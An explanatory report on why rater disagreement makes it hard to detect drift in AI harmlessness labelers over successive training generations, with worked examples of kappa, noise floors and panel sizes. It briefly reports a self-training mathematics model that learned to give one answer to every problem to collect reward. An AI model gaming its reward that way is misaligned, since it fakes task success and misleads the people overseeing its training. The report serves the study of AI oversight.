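# How disagreement among human raters limits the detection of drift in AI harmlessness labels

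## How AI harmlessness labels are checked against human panels

A harmlessness label is a judgment of whether a text is harmful, unsafe or offensive, given as a category or a score. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these labels to train models to avoid dangerous or abusive answers and to measure how well the training worked. Paid human raters used to supply the labels, but language models increasingly do so. A model used this way is called an AI labeler, or a "judge" in papers on model evaluation.

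An AI labeler can help to train a model that later takes over the labeling. If the first labeler is a little too lenient, the second may inherit that leniency and add more. Developers can check for this drift by having a panel of people label the same texts and comparing the two sets of labels. But people disagree widely about what is harmful, so two panels can give different results for a labeler that has not changed, and that difference can hide a small change in the labeler.

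### How a model produces the labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the method, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic used to train a harmless chatbot without human labels for harm. They started from 16 short principles. They had the chatbot write two responses to a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. They then gave a second model both responses, one randomly chosen principle and a few worked examples, and asked it a multiple-choice question about which response was less harmful. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

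The second model's probabilities for the two options became the label, so a close call could enter the data as 60 to 40 rather than as a win for one option. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 such comparisons. They trained a preference model, which gives any response a single score, on a mix of these and human comparisons about helpfulness. They then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give responses that scored well. People were not involved again until crowdworkers compared the finished models.

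Many current AI labelers assess one response at a time. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses a commercial judge that receives a prompt, a response and a fixed question about whether the response meaningfully helps to cause harm. The judge returns the probability that it does, and the model in training earns a reward of one minus that probability. In the last stage, two human annotators label 200 responses from the end of training.

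A model trained with AI labels can become the labeler for the next model. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) use a finished model's verdicts on whether a text is safe to steer a new model during pretraining. They write that the finished model is "typically trained from a previous iteration of the self-improving cycle". One of their labelers was also trained on another model's labels. The researchers had a larger model judge each text eight times and kept only the texts on which all eight verdicts matched. This gives clean training data but removes the texts on which the larger model's verdicts differed, presumably the ones where a labeler's standard matters most.

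Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in its 2026 announcement of a new constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, and Anthropic can train future versions of Claude on that data. A generation is one round of such a loop, in which a model learns from labels and then either it or another model becomes the labeler.

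### Why the check falls to people

In mathematics, a loop of this kind can be checked against an answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, the most common final answer was treated as correct, and every solution that matched it earned a reward. On one set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy on separate test problems rose for the first 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, so its solutions matched one another and earned the reward.

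Shafayat and colleagues could see the collapse because the test problems came from competitions with known answers. Harmlessness labels can't be checked this way because they have no answer key. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists actions whose helpfulness or harmfulness is "a matter of opinion" as one of the difficulties of training on human feedback.

A second AI labeler is a poor substitute for a human panel's labels. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that using models to evaluate models can add uncertainty when the process isn't tied to human judgment or task success. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses an AI judge only for comparison, not as ground truth, citing earlier work in which AI judges of harmfulness did little better than chance on adversarial material.

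For now, a human panel has to decide what counts as harmful. Running the old labeler and the new one on the same texts shows whether the labels have changed, but not whether they have become worse, since the new labeler may have corrected the old one's mistakes. Old texts may also not resemble what newer models write.

A panel is a much weaker reference than an answer key, though. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental-health responses, concludes that when experts disagree badly, a label probably reflects the rater's framework more than the quality of the response. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label would be most dangerous.

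### Label drift through three generations

Label drift is a systematic change between generations in the labels an AI labeler gives to comparable items. Suppose a labeler scores responses from 0 to 10 for harmfulness, and a score of 5 or more counts as "harmful". Here are its scores for four responses, with those of its two successors:

| Response | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
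| Steps for picking a neighbour's lock | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| A joke that mocks an ethnic group | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Sleeping-pill doses with no warning | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Summary of a news story about a burglary | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first labeler marks three responses as harmful, the second marks two, and the third marks one. Only one label changes at each step, so neither step looks alarming. But a model trained on the third set learns that the joke is fine, and those labels don't show that it used to count as harmful.

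This is a shift in overall strictness. The order of the four responses never changes, so the correlation between the first and third columns is exactly 1. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that two raters can correlate perfectly while one always scores higher. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found AI essay graders that correlated about equally well with human scores, yet their scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

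Drift can also change which of two responses counts as worse. If the third labeler had instead given the four responses 8, 5, 6 and 2, the average and the number of harmful labels would be the same as in generation 1, but the pill doses would rank above the joke. Anyone who tracked only the share of harmful labels would miss this change, and a model trained on comparisons between responses would learn the opposite preference for that pair.

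The labeler may instead lose discrimination, which means it separates harmful from harmless text less sharply. Scores of 6, 5, 5 and 5 again have the same average, but the lock-picking steps now score only one point above the news summary, and all four responses count as harmful. At the extreme, the labeler gives every text the same score, much as every problem got the same answer in the mathematics experiment.

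Real labelers can show several of these differences at once, and a suitable statistical model can separate them. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) does this for hate speech with a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that splits each rating into contributions from the comment, the survey question, the rater and the answer category. Nine language models answered a ten-question survey that more than 11,000 people had already used to rate social media comments. The models and people ranked the comments in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. However, on questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models had a much higher threshold than people for agreeing that a comment qualified.

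Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52). This result compares models at a single point in time, so it does not show drift, but it suggests that replacing a labeler with a more capable one could lead to fewer comments being labeled hateful even if nothing had gone wrong in the training loop.

### Inter-rater agreement

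How far a panel can be trusted depends partly on how often its members give the same label. This is inter-rater agreement. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters match, but some matches are luck: two people who flip coins to label texts will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Take two raters who each label the same 100 responses:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: harmless | Total |
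|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: harmful** | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| **Rater A: harmless** | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| **Total** | 44 | 56 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 48 = 88 responses, so the observed agreement is 0.88. To find the agreement that luck alone would give, suppose that each rater kept the same totals but handed out the labels at random. Both would say "harmful" with probability 0.48 × 0.44 ≈ 0.21 and both would say "harmless" with probability 0.52 × 0.56 ≈ 0.29, which makes 0.50 together. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

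κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also accounts for chance, by comparing the raters' disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce. It can be used with any number of raters, with missing labels and with graded scales.

If harmful responses are rare but the 12 disagreements stay the same, both raters might call the same 2 responses harmful and the same 86 harmless. They still agree on 88 out of 100. But rater A now says "harmless" 90 times and rater B 94 times, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 0.85, and kappa drops to 0.19. The low kappa reflects real disagreement that the 88% hides, because the raters agreed on only 2 of the 14 responses that at least one of them called harmful.

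Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show the same effect in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, with two veterinary examiners who decided whether dogs were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes and passed nearly all of those 53, yet kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, but kept the number of agreements at 53, kappa rose to 0.77.

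Safety labels are often this lopsided, with nearly every response getting the same label. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had AI judges assess the same responses in six languages. On responses about regulated advice and automated decisions, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. Another judge gave the same verdict every time, which leaves alpha undefined because the disagreement expected by chance is zero.

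If each generation of chatbots produces fewer harmful responses, kappa between the labeler and the panel can fall from one check to the next even though neither has changed its standard. Anyone who uses kappa to watch for drift could mistake this fall for drift. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each category, which at least shows how much the raters agree on the rare one.

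High agreement among models does not guarantee that their ratings are valid. In Sachdeva and Boudol's data, the nine models agreed well on the question about violence (an alpha of 0.758), but a rating one step higher on its answer scale did not reliably mean a more violent comment.

### A gap with two possible causes

Suppose a developer checks a labeler on 100 responses. The labeler and a human panel each mark 30 as harmful. Two generations later, the developer takes 100 new responses and recruits a new panel with no members from the first. The current labeler marks 26 as harmful, and the new panel marks 30.

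The labeler may have become more lenient. Or the new responses may be milder and the labeler may still be applying the old standard, while the new panel happens to include stricter people. In that case, the first panel might also have marked 26. The developer cannot tell from the totals alone which explanation is right. Drift can also go unnoticed. If the labeler has loosened by four responses in a hundred and the new panel is more lenient by the same amount, their totals will still match.

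In the Constitutional AI work, Bai and colleagues compared a chatbot trained only to be helpful with one trained to be both helpful and harmless. The two chatbots' harmlessness scores were much closer together than those of similar models in the group's previous paper. The chatbots differed slightly from the earlier ones, but the researchers had also started telling raters to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, and had replaced workers from Upwork and MTurk with workers from another company, Surge AI. Bai and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the new instructions. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it because the chatbots, workers and instructions all changed at once.

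A developer can keep the instructions the same more easily than the raters. Raters differ in severity, their general tendency to call things harmful, and each new panel has a different mix of raters. Every panel comparison therefore has a noise floor, which is the smallest drift it can reliably distinguish from differences between the panels. The noise floor depends on how many items the panel rates, how many raters see each item and how much those raters differ. Suppose new panels routinely differ by five harmful labels in a hundred on the same responses. A labeler that loosens by one label in a hundred per generation can then go five generations or more before a comparison detects the drift, and the developer will have trained a model on each generation's labels in the meantime.

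## The smallest drift that a panel comparison can detect

A developer can calculate the noise floor of a panel comparison before recruiting any raters, using a simple model of how people rate and an estimate of how much raters differ in severity.

### The parts of a rating

Suppose rater j judges item i and answers 1 for "harmful" or 0 for "harmless". The model treats the answer as a sum:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

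Here μ is the share of "harmful" answers over all items and raters. The item effect bᵢ is high for a text that most people call harmful. The severity sⱼ is rater j's own share of "harmful" answers minus the average, so someone who calls 45% of the items harmful when the average is 30% has a severity of +0.15. The residual eᵢⱼ is what remains, including rater j's particular reaction to item i and carelessness. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, explains that separating those two requires raters to judge the same item more than once.

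The sum is a simpler relative of the Rasch model. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) fits the same sum to graded ratings from safety datasets, and a logistic version to yes/no ratings. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, argues for related models in AI benchmarking generally.

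Raters can differ in severity even when they agree on most labels. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to about 93% of 1,050 prompt-response pairs, but one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other only 103. They disagreed on 78 pairs, so the first annotator alone must have marked 68 of those as harmful and the second alone only 10. If the disagreements came from carelessness, they would have been split more evenly. If a developer replaced the first annotator with the second, the share of harmful labels would fall from 15.3% to 9.8% with no change in the texts or in any AI labeler.

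Such differences can be consistent. In *VetScore* (2026), a project on checking answers to veterinary questions, annotators rated how much harm a claim could do. The researchers fitted a model with a separate set of thresholds for each annotator and checked how far the ratings strayed from it. Every annotator stayed within the range that counts as consistent, but their standards differed.

### Two fresh panels on the same items

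In a crossed panel, K people each rate the same N items. Such panels are expensive, but some exist. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. In one part of the *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations.

The mean of all the ratings from a crossed panel is

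μ + average item effect + average of K severities + average of NK residuals

A fresh panel then rates the same items two generations later. The overall mean and the item effects are the same for both panels, so they drop out of the difference between the two panel means. Only the severities and the residuals remain. If severity has variance σₛ² across raters, the average of K independent severities has variance σₛ²/K. If the residual has variance σₑ², the average of NK residuals has variance σₑ²/NK. The panels are independent of each other, so their variances add:

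Variance of the difference = 2 × (σₛ²/K + σₑ²/NK)

The number of items, N, appears only in the second term. As the panel rates more items, its members' odd reactions and mistakes average out, but the same K people rate every item, each with the same severity. The variance therefore falls towards 2σₛ²/K but never below it. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter states that "adding items does nothing if the problem is rater disagreement".

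This noise adds uncertainty to the estimate of drift, which is the change in the gap between the AI labeler and people. On a frozen set of items, the developer can count the old and new AI labels exactly, so the uncertainty about the gap comes from the panels.

### From the standard error to the noise floor

The square root of the variance above is the standard error, the typical size of a difference between two panels when nothing has drifted. Under the usual 5% two-sided test, the developer raises the alarm when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true drift of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the difference as to enlarge it. For the alarm to go off 80% of the time, the drift has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

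Detectable drift ≈ 2.8 × √[2 × (σₛ²/K + σₑ²/NK)]

A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real effect, and 80% is the customary minimum. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) call the smallest effect that a test can detect with that power the minimum detectable effect. They used this measure to examine human evaluations of machine-written text, and warned that a simulation may overstate a study's power if it treats all raters as identical.

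The next table uses illustrative values of 0.15 for the severity standard deviation (SD) and 0.4 for the residual SD. The floors are in percentage points of items called harmful.

| Raters per panel (K) | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.7 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

Increasing the number of items from 10 to 100 lowers the smallest drift that a panel comparison can detect, but going from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by less than a point and takes ten times the work. Even panels of 100 raters can't reliably detect a drift of five points, which would take about 140 raters per panel. Detecting a drift of one point would take about 3,500 per panel, because halving the smallest detectable drift requires four times as many raters.

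A developer who ignores differences in severity among raters will underestimate the uncertainty in a panel comparison. Suppose there are two panels of 20 people, each person rates 1,000 items, about 30% of ratings are "harmful", and there is no drift. If the developer treats the 20,000 ratings in each panel as independent, the standard error of the gap between panels appears to be about half a percentage point, when it is actually nearly five points. Any gap above 0.9 points then looks significant, and about 85% of such pairs of panels will have a gap that large.

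This problem gets worse with more data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied it with AI judges in place of people. In its simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals left out the error that comes from the choice of judge and prompt. As the number of items grew, the intervals narrowed but that error stayed the same size, so they contained the true value less and less often.

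A severity SD of 0.15 is slightly below an estimate from the DICES ratings, in which 252 people judged 1,340 conversations with a chatbot. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) fitted a related model to these ratings. Converted to the share of conversations called unsafe, its estimate of the spread in severity is an SD of about 0.18. In the fitted model, a rater in the middle of the range calls about 24% of the conversations unsafe, a rater one SD stricter calls 47% unsafe, and a rater one SD more lenient calls 9% unsafe. With an SD of 0.18 and many items, the smallest detectable drift is about 32 percentage points for panels of 5 raters, 16 for panels of 20 and 7 for panels of 100.

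The way the researchers combined answers probably widened that spread. Each person answered 16 to 24 safety questions about a conversation, and a single "unsafe" answer made the whole judgment unsafe, so small differences in strictness on each question added up. The researchers had already excluded 31 raters as unreliable, which may have narrowed the spread.

Raters can differ far less in severity on other tasks. Card and colleagues estimated rater SDs between 0 and 0.11, on a 0-to-1 scale, for tasks such as judging translations and summaries. In Sunkavalli's essay data, the two trained human raters of each essay set differed in average severity by only 0.7% to 1% of the score range, while the AI judges were spread over 15% to 33% of it. If safety raters could match those essay raters, the smallest drift a panel of five could detect would be roughly one point. But essay raters work from a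 detailed scoring guide and don't have to decide whether a joke about an ethnic group is acceptable.

### Why people count for more than ratings

In a crossed panel, the number of people and the number of ratings per item are the same. They needn't be. Suppose a panel supplies 2,000 ratings, five for each of 400 items, and the developer divides the work among R different people. The severity term is then σₛ²/R, whatever the number of ratings. With the same illustrative SDs as before:

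| People in each panel (R) | Items per person | Noise floor (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 26.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 3.8 |

Every row has the same total number of ratings, with five per item. The smallest detectable drift shrinks as the panel grows because each person's severity affects fewer ratings. The last row is hardly practical, since someone who rates a single item still has to read the instructions, and the developer can't spot careless work from one rating. But going from 20 people to 100 may add little expense beyond recruitment. Homan and colleagues similarly advise having each person rate fewer items and assigning more people to each item when the budget is tight.

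A large number of ratings can make a small panel look more precise than it is. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), 17 annotators produced 47,408 harm ratings in the first phase and 12 produced 34,848 in the second. If two such panels had no members in common, the residual variance would be divided by tens of thousands and fall close to zero, but the severity variance would be divided by only 17 and 12.

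The DICES study came closer to what the formula requires. In two phases, it had two pools of 96 people rate the same 990 conversations. Thirteen people were in both pools, and each pool made more than 31,000 judgments. With a severity SD of 0.18, even a comparison of those pools has a noise floor of about 7 points.

Matching the two panels on age, gender and ethnicity removes little of the difference between them, because these traits explain little of why some raters are stricter than others. When Saakyan and colleagues added such traits to their model, the variance between raters fell by about 5% on average across eight datasets. Adding the raters' cultural region instead gave about the same reduction. The floor depends on the square root of the variance, so a 5% reduction would lower a floor of 26.6 points to 25.9.

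### Four ways to compare two generations

Fresh panels are the hardest way to look for drift, and a developer has other options. They differ in which sources of noise cancel.

| Comparison | What adds noise | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new labeler on frozen items, no people | The labelers' own randomness | Whether the labels changed |
| Old and new labeler against one panel, frozen items | For the size of the change, nothing more; for the verdict on it, the panel's severity | Which labeler is closer to that panel |
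| Fresh panel each time, frozen items | Severities and residuals of two panels | Whether the gap between labeler and people changed |
| Fresh panel and fresh items each time | The same, plus the choice of items | The same, if the new items are comparable |

Comparing the old and new labelers on the same frozen items, without human raters, is by far the most sensitive method. If the old labeler marked 300 of 1,000 items as harmful and the new one marks 260, the share has dropped by four percentage points, and rater severity has no effect on that difference. But the difference doesn't show whether the new labels are worse.

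Adding a single panel doesn't change the count. Let A₁ and A₂ be the shares that the old and new labelers mark as harmful, and P the panel's share. The change in the signed gap is

(A₂ − P) − (A₁ − P) = A₂ − A₁

The panel's severity and all its other characteristics cancel out of the comparison. The raters contribute only a judgment on the items whose labels changed. If they call most of those items harmful, the old labels were closer to human opinion. Severity affects this judgment, because a lenient panel tends to agree with a labeler that has become more lenient. Still, the judgment contains the error of only one panel rather than two.

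Differences in strictness also cancel out less completely when people rate the responses of two chatbots directly, because a rater may be stricter with the newer chatbot than with the older one. Card and colleagues found that raters differ in how much they favor one system over another, with standard deviations of up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The full formula applies when each comparison uses a fresh panel. An AI labeler can differ from people without having drifted, so the developer should look at the change in the gap, not its size. For example, all nine models in Sachdeva and Boudol's main comparison called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater did.

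Fresh items add another source of variance, because the gap between an AI label and human opinion varies from item to item and a new sample will have a somewhat different average gap by chance. If that gap has variance σ_d² across items, two samples of N items add 2σ_d²/N to the variance. With 20 raters, 100 items and an assumed σ_d of 0.35, the smallest detectable drift rises from about 14 points to 20. This part of the noise does shrink with more items, and at 1,000 the smallest detectable drift is back to about 14 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls it data noise and compares models question by question on the same items to gain statistical power. Adding items does not help, though, if newer chatbots write a different kind of response and the fresh items reflect that.

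### When labels change but the total does not

The calculations so far miss drift that changes which items are called harmful but not how many. In one of Messing's experiments, three AI judges labeled 141 responses as safe or unsafe. The largest source of variation, at 44% of the total, was differences in how individual judges treated particular responses. The judges disagreed much more about which responses were safe than about how many were. Replacing one such judge with another could therefore flip labels in both directions while barely changing the number labeled unsafe.

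To catch this, the developer can measure how often the AI labels agree with individual raters. Suppose that on each item a share p of people choose the majority label, and that the old labeler always chooses it too. Its agreement with a randomly chosen rater is then p. If the new labeler flips to the other label, it agrees with only the minority, 1 − p. Each flip costs p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. When a fraction f of the items flips, average agreement falls by

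f(2p − 1)

The more evenly people are split, the less a flip costs. Here is what happens when 5% of the items flip:

| People in the majority (p) | Agreement before | Agreement after | Ratings needed per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | about 520 |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | about 2,900 |
| 60% | 60% | 59% | about 38,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

The last column again assumes 80% power and a 5% test, and it counts independent ratings, each from a different person on a different item. The required number of ratings grows steeply for two reasons. At a 60/40 split, the signal is 1 point instead of 4.5, which multiplies the number by about 20. Individual ratings are also much less predictable, which multiplies it by another three to four. At 50/50, the labeler agrees with half of the people whichever label it gives, so this measure can't detect the flip.

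Unfortunately, contested items are probably where labels flip most easily. An AI labeler that becomes slightly more lenient will change its labels on texts near its threshold but still label a bomb recipe harmful. People also tend to disagree about texts near the threshold. Li and colleagues wrote prompts at 11 levels of intended harm and found more disagreement among raters in the middle and upper-middle of the scale. In Messing's experiment, the borderline responses, about 6% of the total, accounted for most of the variation.

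In one DICES conversation, a user talks of looking for a "lynching tree" and the chatbot answers cheerfully. Of 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure, so p is about 0.64 if the unsure answers are left out. If a labeler switched from "unsafe" to "safe" on 5% of its items, and those items were all as divisive as this one, its agreement with human raters would fall by only 1.4 points.

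Differences in severity between raters make drift even harder to detect. A strict rater agrees more often with a labeler's "harmful" labels and less often with its "harmless" ones. These effects cancel if the labeler uses the two labels equally often. If it marks a share q of items as harmful, a fraction |2q − 1| of the rater's severity passes into the agreement score. Safety data usually have many more items with one label than the other. When 10% of items are labeled harmful, 80% of the severity passes into the score, and the smallest change in agreement that a comparison of two fresh 20-person panels can detect is more than 10 points. That is over twice the drop that the table gives for the easiest case.

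If the old labeler is still available, the developer can use far fewer ratings by running both labelers on the same items and asking people only about those whose labels flipped. About 190 independent ratings are then enough to show that a 60% majority agrees with the old labels. The panel comparison needs 38,000 in each generation because the labels on 95% of its items did not change.

Even this won't help when the panel splits 50/50, because there is no majority for the labeler to depart from. Half of the panel approves of such flips, but a model trained on the new labels will still learn to give answers that the other half considers harmful and that the previous model learned to avoid.

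### Majority votes do not remove the problem

Developers often combine several raters' answers into a majority vote, which gives a more stable standard to check against on items where nearly everyone agrees. If 95% of raters would choose one label and 5% the other, two fresh panels of five raters reach different majorities only about 0.2% of the time.

On a 60/40 item, the chance that at least three of five random raters choose the more popular label is

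10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683

Two fresh panels disagree when one chooses the popular label and the other doesn't, which happens with probability 2 × 0.683 × 0.317 ≈ 0.43. So the "correct" label changes between panels on about 43% of such items, although nobody's opinion has changed. With 25 raters per item the figure is still about 26%, and reducing it to 4% takes about 100 raters.

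The majority vote also discards information, because a 3–2 result and a 5–0 result count the same. A developer who checks the labeler against five-person majorities needs about 10,400 items in each generation, or 52,000 ratings, to detect flips on 5% of a set of 60/40 items. Comparing the labeler with individual ratings takes 38,000 ratings.

More raters per item help. Using simulations, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that as many as 100 ratings per item can be a good use of a fixed budget. But their simulations treat each item's ratings as an anonymous sample, so no rater is strict on every item. In a real panel, the same five people may vote on everything, and if three of them are strict, the votes on many contested items will lean the same way.

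### Where the assumptions fail

The model adds a rater's severity equally to every item, which can't be exactly right for yes/no labels. Strict and lenient raters alike will call a cake recipe harmless, so severity mainly affects the labels on debatable items. The severity SD therefore depends on the items as well as the raters. A test set full of borderline texts will have a higher noise floor than a sample of ordinary chatbot traffic, so a developer can't safely use an estimate from one for the other.

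Severity can also vary by subject. Li and colleagues found that people's political affiliation and sexual orientation affected how much weight they gave to harm to children. AI raters show similar patterns. Sachdeva and Boudol tested 126 combinations of a model and a group targeted by a comment, and in 82 of them the model was significantly more likely or less likely to see hatefulness than its overall severity implied. If a rater is strict about some subjects and lenient about others, the differences average out only as more subjects are added, so a thousand items on three subjects may be little better than a few dozen.

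The formula also assumes that both panels are random draws from the same population. A new recruitment company or a different country can shift the average severity of the whole pool. Increasing K does not remove the resulting difference between the panels, and the standard error does not include it. A change in public opinion between the two measurements has the same effect, although in that case the second panel may be right to differ.

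The factor of 2.8 is too low for very small panels because it applies only when the developer knows the severity SD. In practice, the developer has to estimate the SD from the raters in the panels. With five raters in each panel, accounting for this extra uncertainty with a standard t-test raises the smallest detectable drift from about 27 points to 30.

The agreement formula assumes that every flip goes against the majority, but a new labeler will usually correct some of the old one's mistakes as well. If a fraction f₁ of the items flips away from the majority and f₂ flips towards it, with the same p for both, agreement falls by (f₁ − f₂)(2p − 1). If a new labeler flips 10% of the items, half in each direction, agreement does not fall.

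## Agreement in routine safety annotation

Few safety projects publish how much their raters differ in severity. Most have a few people label a sample and then report a single agreement coefficient. In work from 2025 and 2026, these coefficients range from 0.55 to 0.93, and a developer planning a drift check might infer from the higher ones that a new panel would give similar labels.

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that generate video with sound, reports the highest agreement. Three experts, each with at least four years of research experience in AI safety, labeled 32,592 clips as harmful or safe. They were unanimous on 96.26% of the clips, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters) of 0.93. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) has the lowest agreement. Its raters were six university students, who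 judged prompts that were hard for safety classifiers to categorize.

Most projects fall in between. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) had 17 trained annotators score 2,904 responses from four models that accept images as well as text. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic, had two experts label 1,440 responses. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) recruited 18 bilingual annotators for 3,000 responses in 12 South Asian languages and had more than one person label some of them.

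| Project | Raters | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 3 experts | Harmful or safe | Fleiss' kappa 0.93 |
| Van Doren and Ford | 17 trained annotators | Five-point harm scale | Alpha about 0.80 |
| *SalamahBench* | 2 experts | Safe or unsafe | Kappa 0.71 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 18 bilingual annotators | Safe, unsafe, refusal, ambiguous | Kappa 0.67 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | 6 students | Four-point scale, merged into two labels | Kappa 0.55 |

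### Why the figures vary so much

Agreement depends heavily on which items are labeled. Ferrao and colleagues ran a large set of prompts through three classifiers and kept those with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. This removed nearly all the prompts that people would find easy to label. The students could also flag a prompt as too ambiguous to label, and the researchers dropped 11.4% of the annotations, mostly for that reason. If the students had been forced to choose a label, kappa would probably have been even lower.

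Leaving out cases can also raise an agreement coefficient. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators decided whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse in 27,819 cases, and they agreed on 85.51%. Kappa for "warn" versus "review" was 0.817, but this covers only the cases in which both annotators chose one of those two options. It excludes 3,514 of their 4,032 disagreements, because at least one annotator chose "allow" or "refuse" in those cases.

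How often raters agree also depends on the question they answer. Jiang and colleagues gave their experts a description of the harmful scene each prompt was meant to produce, and a clip counted as harmful only if it showed that scene. A clip that was disturbing in some other way counted as safe. Comparing a video with a description is a much narrower task than deciding whether something is harmful, so it's no surprise that three specialists nearly always gave the same answer.

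Raters have more ways to disagree when there are more categories. When the two *SalamahBench* experts sorted responses into three safety classes instead of two, their raw agreement fell from 85.8% to 78.1% and kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.60. A graded scale doesn't necessarily lower the agreement coefficient, though, because alpha can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

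The share of harmful items also affects chance-corrected agreement. Jiang and colleagues' experts were unanimous on 96.4% of clips from one video generator and 96.8% from another. Yet kappa was 0.86 for the first, where about 92% of clips were harmful, and 0.96 for the second, where 52% were. Van Doren and Ford found notably lower agreement on responses from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which were harmful about 11% of the time, compared with 62% for the most vulnerable model. They attribute this to Claude's frequent refusals rather than to real disagreement about harm. Their explanation fits the fact that chance-corrected coefficients can be low when nearly every item gets the same rating, even if raters rarely disagree.

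### One audit, two standards

The audit of 1,050 responses in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* shows that an agreement coefficient reveals little about how severely raters judge. The first annotator marked 161 responses as harmful and the second marked 103, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. The AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked 163.

The humans disagreed on 78 responses. Depending on the measure, those 78 disagreements look serious or trivial:

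| Measure | Agreement expected by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Not considered | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The three coefficients differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. In PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, the estimate is always one half when there are two labels. Gwet's AC1 uses 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters call harmful. Here π is 12.6%, which gives 0.22. As harm becomes rarer, this estimate shrinks while kappa's grows, so AC1 stays high when kappa falls sharply. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, one of the two annotators gave every item the same label on some tasks. Kappa was exactly zero on those tasks, while AC1 and raw agreement remained high.

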